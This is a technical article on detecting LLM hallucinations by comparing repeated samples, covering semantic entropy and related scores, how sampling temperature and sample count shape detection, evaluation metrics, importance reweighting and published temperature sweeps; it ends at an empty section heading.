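# Sampling temperature, decoding settings and sample count in consistency-based hallucination detection

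## How repeated sampling is used to detect hallucinations

Consistency-based hallucination detection is a way to spot false statements by a large language model without looking anything up. The user asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. The method needs only the model's text, so it works on commercial systems that expose nothing else. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, divides the detectors that work from text alone into those that rely on the model's stated confidence and those that compare repeated answers.

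*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to illustrate the intuition behind comparing answers. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" almost none. After "John Smith is a", nothing in the training text favours one profession, so the probability spreads over many words and each new attempt may produce a different one. Agreement between answers is therefore a rough sign that the model has learned relevant information.

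How much disagreement appears depends on the question. It also depends on how the user draws the answers, and on how many.

### One question from start to finish

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation.

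The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, describe three common decoding rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question should give the same answer each time. Random (or "multinomial") sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. A single different token can change the answer, as when "D" is drawn instead of "C" in the name of a drug's target. Beam search extends several of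 the most probable partial answers at once and returns a list of distinct answers.

The user can change several settings. Temperature, $T$, divides the model's raw token scores before they are converted to probabilities, and a higher $T$ gives more varied text. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, while top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. The random seed determines which tokens are drawn. The last setting, $N$, is the number of extra answers.

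Detection starts with the scored answer, the one whose truth is in question. Suppose it is "KRAS G12D", which is wrong. The user then draws $N = 10$ resamples, further answers to the same prompt that serve only to measure agreement. Say that five of them give G12D, four give G12C and one gives EGFR, another protein. (These counts are invented for illustration.)

The next step is to compare the answers' meanings, because "It targets KRAS G12D" and "The G12D mutant of KRAS" should count as one answer. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same meaning cluster if each entails the other. They check a new answer against one member of each existing cluster and start a new cluster if none matches. Either a general language model or a smaller one trained for the purpose can judge entailment. The model also needs the question as input, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris"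 only when read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, instead turn each answer into a vector and group answers whose vectors are close enough, using a cut-off tuned for each dataset.

Clustering mistakes directly affect the score. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model answered "1998" in one resample and "1 October 1998" in others. Farquhar and colleagues' clustering method treated these as two different meanings and so flagged a correct answer. The method can also group answers that should be kept apart. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the same Oxford group, mentions a case where the system merged "brain" and "central nervous system", although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

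The last steps are to turn the comparisons into a score and set a threshold. When the score is above the threshold, the system can withhold the answer, warn the user or look up the facts. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Pawar and colleagues, who work at a bank, report how many hallucinations their detectors catch when false alarms are capped at 1% to 15% of correct answers.

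### Three ways to score disagreement

SelfCheckGPT's average inconsistency was designed for passages, which it scores sentence by sentence. In one variant, a language model reads each resampled passage and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With $x_i^n$ for the result of checking sentence $i$ against resample $n$, the score is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

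Another variant replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a small entailment classifier's estimate of the probability that the resample contradicts the sentence. In the Sotorasib example, five of the ten resamples fail to support "KRAS G12D", so the yes-or-no version gives a score of 0.5.

The dissimilarity score is one minus the average similarity between the scored answer and its resamples. Fadeeva and colleagues define the underlying quantity as an expectation over everything the model might have answered, and estimate it from the draws:

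$$U_D(y_* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[1 - s(y, y_*)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(1 - s(y^{(n)}, y_*)\right)$$

Here $y_*$ is the scored answer and $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. If $s$ is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the example again gives 0.5. A graded $s$ is useful where answers overlap. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates this with the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, where the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different.

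Semantic entropy ignores the scored answer and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over meanings:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ runs over the possible meanings. It is zero when every answer means the same. Nobody can list all the meanings a model might produce, so $P(c \mid x)$ has to come from the resamples, and there are two usual ways to get it.

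The plug-in estimate takes the observed frequencies at face value: $P(c \mid x)$ becomes $n_c/N$, where $n_c$ is the number of resamples in cluster $c$. For counts of 5, 4 and 1, with natural logarithms,

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

Ten resamples with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the highest value this estimate can reach at $N = 10$. Farquhar and colleagues call this estimator discrete semantic entropy, and Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) call it the histogram estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) point out that it is the standard plug-in estimator from statistics, which is too low on average in small samples.

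The probability-weighted estimate adds up the model's sequence probabilities for the sampled answers in each cluster, then rescales the totals to sum to one. If the three totals are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02, they become 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03, and the entropy is about 0.82. The stray EGFR answer now has a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the plug-in estimate. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues replace each sequence's log-probability with its average per token, so that answers do not look improbable just because they are long. They concede that this has little theoretical justification. They found that the plug-in version performs about as well, which is useful because many commercial systems do not reveal token probabilities.

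Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which belongs to the question, from confidence, which belongs to one particular answer. This explains why these scores can disagree. If the scored answer had been "EGFR", the dissimilarity score would have risen from 0.5 to 0.9, but the semantic entropy would not have changed. Lin and colleagues found that confidence predicts more reliably than uncertainty whether a given response is correct.

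### Why the scored answer and the resamples use different temperatures

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten resamples at $T = 1$, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, and compute the entropy from those. They also draw one answer at $T = 0.1$, which they treat as the model's "best generation", and judge only that answer right or wrong.

The scored answer represents what a careful user would receive, so it should be close to the model's most likely answer. If it were drawn at $T = 1$ in the Sotorasib example, it would be "EGFR" about one time in ten, and the evaluation would then grade an unlucky draw. The resamples, however, are meant to reveal the alternatives. At $T = 0.1$, most of them would repeat the most likely answer, even on questions where another answer was almost as likely.

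Other researchers also generate the main answer at a low temperature and the comparison samples at a higher one, though their settings vary. Manakul and colleagues produce the main response at temperature zero with beam search and compare it with 20 samples at $T = 1$. McCabe and colleagues reuse the 2024 protocol's temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, again with ten resamples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pairs a greedy answer with 15 samples at $T = 0.5$. Farquhar and colleagues remark that their method did not seem particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but this may not hold for a difference as large as that between 0.5 and 1.0.

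The protocol needs an extra stage for longer text, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in that one begins with family and the other with career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into single factual claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. They compute the entropy over those answers together with the original claim, then average over the questions. They tested this on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from biographies of 21 people.

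### Measuring how well a detector works

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.2 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer.

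The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, starts from a different use: the system refuses its most uncertain answers, and the question is how much better the rest become. Plot the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected, and take the area under that curve. Fadeeva and colleagues then compare it with two other curves, one for random rejection and one for an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first:

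$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{\text{unc}} - AUC_{\text{rnd}}}{AUC_{\text{oracle}} - AUC_{\text{rnd}}}$$

A PRR of 0 means the method is no better than random rejection, and 1 means it is as good as the oracle. Unlike AUROC, which needs each output to be labelled right or wrong, PRR also accepts graded quality scores, so it suits summaries and translations.

PRR figures from different papers are not always comparable, because researchers cut the curve off at different points. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first 50% of rejections, since refusing more than half of all answers is rarely practical. Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, count the first 75%. The cutoff can change the PRR considerably. For the four answers above, adding up the gains over random rejection after one, two and three refusals gives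 a PRR of 0.57, while stopping after two gives 0.25.

### Guesses and repeated errors

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. Asking the question again with another seed tests whether the answer is arbitrary, because an arbitrary answer will probably change.

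Sampled answers can also vary because a question has more than one correct answer. For example, a model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War may alternate between them when asked to name one. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of matched questions to measure how much this weakens detection. Semantic entropy's PRR averaged 0.589 across five models on questions with a single correct answer and 0.429 on versions that allowed several.

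The more serious gap is that repeated sampling misses errors the model makes consistently. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training text, or it may reason wrongly in the same way every time. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) news release, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The resamples then all share one meaning and form a single cluster, so the plug-in estimate is zero, just as it would be for a fact the model knows well. In the benchmarks of Pawar and colleagues, between 39% and 99% of hallucinated answers were single-cluster cases, depending on the dataset.

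Tan and colleagues formally define the repeated error as a self-consistent error, in which the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples have the same meaning as that answer. They call all other errors inconsistent. They tested detectors on each type separately, with four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores partly follow from the definition, since errors selected for perfect agreement will have an entropy near zero. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so they can have higher entropy than the errors, which can push the AUROC below 0.5.

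A different model may help more than resampling the same one when the errors are self-consistent, meaning that the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Llama 3.1 70B made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

However, whether an error counts as a guess or a repeated error depends on the temperature and the number of samples. Some of the errors that never changed in Tan and colleagues' 15 draws at $T = 0.5$ might well have changed at $T = 1$, or in a hundred draws, and would then have counted as guesses that a detector could catch.

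## How temperature changes the spread of sampled answers

### The formula and its limits

The softmax function turns a model's raw token scores, called logits, into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the score of token $v$, temperature enters as a divisor:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the model's own distribution, $p$. Dividing the scores by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is one:

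$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) shows that the softmax denominator at $T = 1$ cancels because it is the same for every token. Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but not their ranking. If one token is 18 times as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is 324 times as likely at $T = 0.5$ and about 4 times as likely at $T = 2$.

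As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token (unless there is a tie), and sampling turns into greedy decoding. As $T$ goes to infinity, every token becomes equally likely. Between these limits the entropy of a single next-token choice can only rise with $T$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove this by computing the slope, which in terms of $T$ is

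$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

where the variance is that of the raw score of a token drawn at temperature $T$. A variance is never negative, so neither is the slope.

High temperatures can add far more randomness than the model's own uncertainty would. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, cite a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens for one Mistral model, which allows an entropy of up to about 11.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). When two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is only 0.69 nats.

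### Small changes compound over a long answer

Suppose a model samples a 20-token answer, and at every step the favoured token has probability 0.9 at $T = 1$ and a single alternative has 0.1. Setting $T = 0.5$ raises the favoured token's probability to 0.988, and $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.75. The chance of drawing the favoured token all 20 times is 0.78 at $T = 0.5$, 0.12 at $T = 1$ and 0.003 at $T = 2$.

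Unlikely tokens accumulate in the same way. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the combined probability of all implausible tokens at a few percent per step. At 3%, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one. A single implausible token can make the rest of the text go wrong, because the model generates each new token from the text so far.

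Temperatures above 1 increase the total probability of the unlikely tokens. For example, the right token at one step might have probability 0.9999, with the remaining 0.0001 spread evenly over the other 131,071 tokens.

| $T$ | Chance of a stray token at one step | Chance of at least one in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 87% |
| 2 | 78% | almost 100% |

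An even spread is the worst case, and a real model would degrade less. But the sudden collapse is realistic, since *HalluDial* (2024), a benchmark of hallucinations in dialogue, found that the hallucination rate stayed fairly stable as temperature rose and then jumped. This sudden jump is one reason users often combine temperature with top-p or top-k, which cut off the tail of unlikely tokens.

Temperature acts on each token separately, so entropy is guaranteed to rise with $T$ for a single step but not for a whole answer. Mattei and Loureiro give a counterexample in which a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 0, the second token is 99% certain, while after a 1 it is close to a coin toss. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, so the second token is close to a coin toss more often. The entropy of the two-token text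 is about 1.08 nats at $T = 0.1$ and 1.05 at $T = 0.5$, so raising the temperature makes the text slightly less varied. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether this matters for real language models.

### A known question and a guessed one

A hallucination detector needs sampled answers to vary more when the model lacks the information to answer a question than when it has it. Suppose two questions each have three possible answers, and every answer is a single token with a distinct meaning, so the power rule applies directly to meanings. The answers have probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on the question the model has the information to answer, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the other.

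At $T = 0.5$ the power $1/T$ is 2. Squaring the guessed probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum of 0.38 gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The same steps at other temperatures produce these entropies:

| $T$ | Top answer, known | Top answer, guessed | Entropy, known | Entropy, guessed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
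| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.23 |

At $T = 0.25$, the guessed question can look like the known one. Ten resamples would all be identical about 24% of the time, and the plug-in entropy estimate would then be zero. Raising the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ narrows the gap between the two questions. The known question's entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.85, while the guessed question's is already close to the maximum for three answers, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and has little room to rise. The gap is widest near $T = 0.6$, at about 0.83, but another pair of questions would have a different optimum.

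The guessed question has the higher entropy in every row, so a detector with the exact probabilities would rank the two questions correctly at any of these temperatures. AUROC depends only on ranking, but the size of the entropy gap still matters because the score comes from a handful of resamples. Chance variation in their counts can more easily reverse the ranking when the gap is small.

With other distributions, changing the temperature can change which question has the higher entropy. Suppose the model's probabilities for one question are split 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers, while for another, one answer has probability 0.8 and twenty others have 0.01 each. At $T = 1$ the second question has the higher entropy, 1.10 against 0.67. At $T = 0.5$ its tail almost vanishes and its entropy falls to 0.03, against 0.62 for the first. Which temperature gives the better ranking depends on whether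 the long tail reflects ignorance or just noise.

Thresholds do not carry over between temperatures. The guessed question scores 0.85 at $T = 0.5$, and the known question gets the same score at $T = 2$, so anyone who changes the temperature has to set the threshold again.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, describes how sampling at higher temperatures covers the possible meanings more fully but produces less accurate answers on average. An intermediate temperature worked best in that paper's experiments, though Pawar and colleagues found no consistent gain from the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures.

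### Confident errors stay hidden at every temperature

On a third question, the model is confidently wrong. It gives a false answer with probability 0.9 and two other answers, one of them correct, with probability 0.05 each, the same probabilities as for the known question. The temperature formula depends only on these probabilities and $T$, so the two questions have the same entropy at every $T$, and their most likely answers have the same expected dissimilarity score. More resamples would only estimate that score more precisely.

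*HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations that occur despite high certainty, found errors with low semantic entropy in Mistral models at $T = 1$ and even more of them at $T = 0.5$. The formula predicts this increase, because lowering the temperature pushes entropy towards zero even on questions where the model is uncertain. Low-entropy errors at a low temperature therefore include some that sampling at a higher temperature would reveal.

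That share could be large among Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, which all 15 samples at $T = 0.5$ repeated. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right answer with probability 0.2. All 15 samples would then repeat the wrong answer 3.5% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples would repeat it 40% of the time.

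### Variation in meaning, in wording and from garbled text

Real answers are longer than one token, and the same meaning has many wordings. The total entropy of the sampled texts splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

Semantic entropy is meant to measure variation in meaning and ignore variation in wording. Raising the temperature usually increases both, because temperature acts on tokens. On a known question, most of the extra variety at a higher $T$ may be harmless rephrasing. Good clustering groups these rephrasings together, but each new phrasing could lead to another mistake like the one that separated "1998" from "1 October 1998".

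Wording also affects how temperature shifts probability between meanings. In the Sotorasib example, suppose the model samples each wording as a single draw, with one wording for G12D at probability 0.5 and five for G12C at 0.1 each. At $T = 1$ the two meanings are equally likely. At $T = 0.5$ G12D rises to 83%, because its probability is concentrated in one wording, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 31%. The power rule therefore holds for individual texts, but for meanings only when each has a single wording.

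Sampling at high temperature can also produce garbled text. A garbled answer neither entails the other answers nor follows from them, so it forms its own cluster. Suppose a model has learned a fact, and seven of ten resamples state it correctly while the other three are garbled in different ways. Counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give a plug-in entropy of 0.94, as did the counts of 5, 4 and 1 for Sotorasib. This score can't distinguish the two cases, although only the Sotorasib answers reflect uncertainty about the facts.

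The dissimilarity score works somewhat better here. If the garbled answers count as completely different from the scored one, the score is 0.3 for the known fact and 0.5 for the Sotorasib answer. However, it still rises with each garbled resample.

### Sampling at one temperature, reading probabilities at another

Some detectors use the probabilities that the system reports alongside the text, which often ignore the temperature setting. Moslonka and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface and the server program vLLM typically compute the reported log-probabilities from the raw scores, which amounts to $T = 1$, whatever temperature produced the tokens. vLLM's documentation confirms this default and describes a "processed" mode that returns the values after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied. SGLang, another server program, has the opposite default. According to its *Environment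 Variables* page, it returns post-sampling values unless users switch on the original ones. The same detector code can therefore compute different scores on the two systems.

Moslonka and colleagues use raw probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty at each token of a single answer, which keeps the measure stable even when the user samples at a low temperature. Raw probabilities cause a problem when a formula averages over several samples, because the samples come from the tempered distribution while the probabilities come from the original one. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that, in model training, any average over samples drawn at temperature $T$ is an average under the tempered distribution.

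The common way to estimate entropy from log-probabilities is to average $-\log p(y)$ over the sampled answers $y$. For the guessed question, drawing at $T = 0.5$ but reading probabilities at $T = 1$ gives

$$0.66 \times 0.69 + 0.24 \times 1.20 + 0.11 \times 1.61 \approx 0.91$$

The result, calculated from unrounded values, is a cross-entropy, which mixes the two distributions. It differs from the entropy of either distribution, which is 0.85 at $T = 0.5$ and 1.03 at $T = 1$.

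Repeated texts can also distort the probability-weighted version of semantic entropy. If the user counts each distinct text once, the sampling temperature only affects which texts turn up. But if every repeat adds its probability again, likely texts are favored twice, because they appear more often and each appearance has a larger weight. A text then contributes in proportion to $p^{1/T} \times p = p^{1+1/T}$. Even at $T = 1$ this equals $p^2$, so the guessed question looks as if the user had sampled it at $T = 0.5$. With actual sampling at $T = 0.5$, the exponent is 3 and the three answers get weights of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

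The plug-in estimate avoids the mismatch because it uses no reported probabilities. It estimates the entropy at whatever temperature the user chose. A plain average of dissimilarities also reflects the chosen temperature, although Fadeeva and colleagues define the dissimilarity score under the model's own distribution. If the scored answer is the most likely one on the guessed question, the score under their definition is 0.5, while the average dissimilarity over resamples at $T = 0.5$ would be 0.34.

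### Correcting the difference with importance weights

A user who has sampled at one temperature can still estimate what another would have given. The method is importance weighting: multiply each draw by the probability it should have had, divided by the probability it did have. Going from temperature $T$ back to the model's own distribution, the weight is

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p_T(y)} \propto \frac{p(y)}{p(y)^{1/T}} = p(y)^{\,1-1/T}$$

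The estimated probability of a meaning is then its share of the total weight, counting an answer each time it is sampled. At $T = 0.5$ the weight is $1/p$, so the three answers to the guessed question have weights of 2, 3.3 and 5. Multiplying their tempered probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 by these weights and rescaling to sum to 1 recovers the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) uses the same idea more generally, sampling at one temperature and reweighting to any other.

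Reweighting works badly after sampling at a very low temperature. At $T = 0.25$ the weight is $p^{-3}$, which is 8 for the most likely answer and 125 for the least likely. If nine of ten resamples give the most likely answer and one gives the least likely, their total weights are 72 and 125, so the estimate assigns 63% to an answer whose true probability is 20%. If the rare answer is never sampled, reweighting cannot recover it. *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) reports the same weakness in a different application, where candidates drawn at one low temperature were nearly identical. Its method instead draws candidates at several temperatures and adjusts the weights accordingly. Sampling at a high temperature and then reweighting is safer in this respect, since at $T = 2$ the weight is $\sqrt{p}$ and a single draw of an improbable answer cannot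 dominate the estimate.

For answers longer than one token, the simple weight is only approximate. The formula treats temperature as if it applied once to the probability of the complete answer. In practice the sampler rescales at every step, and each step has its own denominator. The exact weight is

$$\frac{p(y)}{p_T(y)} = p(y)^{\,1-1/T}\,\prod_i Z_i, \qquad Z_i = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<i})^{1/T}$$

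The first factor, $Z_1$, depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for all resamples and cancels. The later factors depend on the words already written, so they differ from one answer to the next. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) shows this dependence explicitly in its notation for the same quantity.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives an example that shows how much applying temperature token by token can distort the probabilities of complete answers. A model produces "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and an irrelevant output with probability 0.1. The first word is therefore "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3. If the irrelevant output counts as one further first token, setting $T = 0.5$ raises "tap" to 0.78, which gives each of its two continuations 0.39, and lowers "close door" to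 0.20. Applying the same temperature to complete answers would have kept all three equal, at 0.32.

The simple weights cannot correct this two-to-one imbalance, because all three answers have the same $p(y)$ and so get the same weight. The missing factor is $Z_2$, which is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ after "tap" and 1 after "close", where only one continuation exists. Including it halves the weight of each "tap" answer and removes the imbalance.

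Computing $Z_i$ requires the probabilities of all tokens at each step. Anyone running the model themselves can avoid this by scoring each answer twice, with and without temperature, and taking the ratio. Commercial interfaces return the probabilities of only the top few tokens; Moslonka and colleagues give OpenAI's maximum as 20. This is usually enough below $T = 1$, because the powers shrink the tail to almost nothing, but it may not be above $T = 1$. Moslonka and colleagues found, on 180,000 tokens from a Mistral model, that the tokens outside the top ten typically had a combined probability below 0.0001. At $T = 2$, a combined probability of 0.0001 would add 3.6 to $Z_i$ in the worst case, where it is spread evenly over those tokens. That is more than the top ten tokens add together.

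This is harder with long texts because the weights multiply from token to token and soon differ enormously. Shih and colleagues used weights in the reverse direction to train a model on whole-sequence temperature, and they had to cap the weights and limit how many tokens ahead they counted.

Sampling at $T = 1$ without truncation makes every weight equal to 1, which avoids the problem. Undoing the temperature also doesn't necessarily help detection. Reweighting from $T = 0.5$ to $T = 1$ would narrow the entropy gap between the known and guessed questions from 0.81 to 0.64.

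## Measured effects of temperature, and ways to choose it

No formula gives the best sampling temperature for a detector, because it depends on how the model spreads its probability on a particular set of questions. Researchers look for it with a sweep, in which they draw resamples for the same questions at several temperatures, compute the detector's scores at each one, and compare the AUROC or PRR. The best value differs across published sweeps.

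### An early result of 0.5

The first temperature sweep appeared in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy. The researchers used OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which a model must answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which asks questions about a given paragraph. Beam search produced the scored answer, and random sampling produced the resamples. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words, in the same order, with the reference answer.

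On both datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy was highest at $T = 0.5$, a compromise between the diversity and the accuracy of the resamples. The scored answer came from a separate beam search. The resamples' accuracy matters because a resample that is wrong by chance disagrees with a correct scored answer, and the detector counts this disagreement as a sign of hallucination.

Clustering also became less accurate at high temperatures. At $T = 1.5$ on CoQA, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source paragraph. The researchers checked 100 clustering decisions by hand and found only 61% correct, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures. Entropy computed from the answers' probabilities without clustering did better than semantic entropy at this temperature. Part of the decline above 0.5 may therefore come from the clustering model, and the best temperature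 might have been higher with a better one.

The two datasets differ in difficulty, with OPT answering 51% of the TriviaQA questions and 82% of the CoQA questions correctly. Because 0.5 was the best temperature for both, the researchers suggested that it might suit other tasks too. But the same group drew its resamples at $T = 1$ in its 2024 paper, and later sweeps found other optima.

### Different optima for different models

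*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) compared Falcon-7B-Instruct, Falcon-40B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (general knowledge), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and BioASQ (biology). The researchers used 1,000 questions from each dataset except SVAMP, which has fewer. They drew every scored answer at $T = 0.1$ and five resamples at temperatures up to 1.0. One language model clustered the resamples and another judged whether the scored answer was correct.

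With semantic entropy, Falcon-40B did best at $T = 0.6$ on TriviaQA and at 0.3 on SVAMP. Falcon-7B-Instruct did best on TriviaQA at 1.0, the highest temperature tested, so its optimum could be higher. The lower optimum on SVAMP may reflect arithmetic errors, which become more common at higher temperatures even on problems the model usually solves.

Cecere and colleagues also report the average result of picking one temperature at random from five values between 0.1 and 1.0. For semantic entropy with Mistral on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.824 at the best temperature and averaged 0.728 for a random pick. For Falcon-40B on Natural Questions, the difference was much smaller, 0.736 against 0.713. One in five random picks is $T = 0.1$, where resamples mostly repeat the scored answer, so someone who avoids very low temperatures would probably lose less AUROC than these figures suggest.

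### Opposite trends on two datasets

Pawar and colleagues studied newer models and a wider range of tasks. They tested thirteen detectors on seven datasets, two of which they built themselves (the last two rows below). The answers came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The table includes the AUROC of plain semantic entropy at $T = 1$ for two of the models.

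| Dataset | Task | Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | Knowledge of finance and law | 200 | 0.508 | 0.507 |
| AmbigQA | Questions with several valid answers | 198 | 0.631 | 0.623 |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several passages | 199 | 0.504 | 0.624 |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 200 | 0.454 | 0.481 |
| Cheque Generation | Reading amounts on handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
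| Financial Summaries | Summarising texts with easily confused names and figures | 171 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| Long-Text QA | Five-part questions about long documents | 30 | 0.475 | 0.620 |

Most of these values are close to guessing, largely because single-cluster cases were so common.

The default was ten resamples at $T = 1.0$, and GPT-4.1 labelled the hallucinations. Some of the thirteen detectors score disagreement alone, while others use the probabilities of individual tokens or combine the two. One detector, Stacked, is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Its inputs are a semantic score, the number of clusters and many token statistics, such as the model's average confidence and how much it varies between resamples. The researchers evaluated it with five-fold cross-validation on each dataset.

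They then repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. On AmbigQA, the average AUROC of the Stacked classifiers peaked at 0.700 at $T = 0.5$ and fell to 0.461 at $T = 1.2$. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.634 at $T = 0.5$ to 0.706 at $T = 1.2$, the highest value in that sweep.

A plausible explanation for the HotpotQA result is that the classifier had more disagreement to work with, because the share of questions whose resamples formed a single cluster fell from 0.89 to 0.79 as the temperature rose. But AmbigQA does not fit this pattern, because its single-cluster rate was highest at the temperature where detection worked best. Across the datasets, raising the temperature generally produced fewer single-cluster cases but did not consistently improve the AUROC.

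These trends are weak evidence about consistency scores themselves, because temperature also changes the token statistics that the Stacked classifiers learn from, and a classifier trained on about 160 questions can vary a lot from run to run. Pawar and colleagues generated GPT-4.1-mini's answers twice at $T = 1.0$, which gives a rough idea of this variation. Averaged over the three Stacked versions, the AUROC in the two runs was 0.55 and 0.46 on AmbigQA, and 0.60 and 0.66 on HotpotQA. The rise of 0.07 on HotpotQA in the temperature sweep is about as large as the difference between these two runs. The fall of 0.24 on AmbigQA is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

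Plain semantic entropy on AmbigQA hardly changed between the two runs, at 0.632 and 0.634. Much of the instability seems to come from the trained classifier.

### A sweep with reweighted samples

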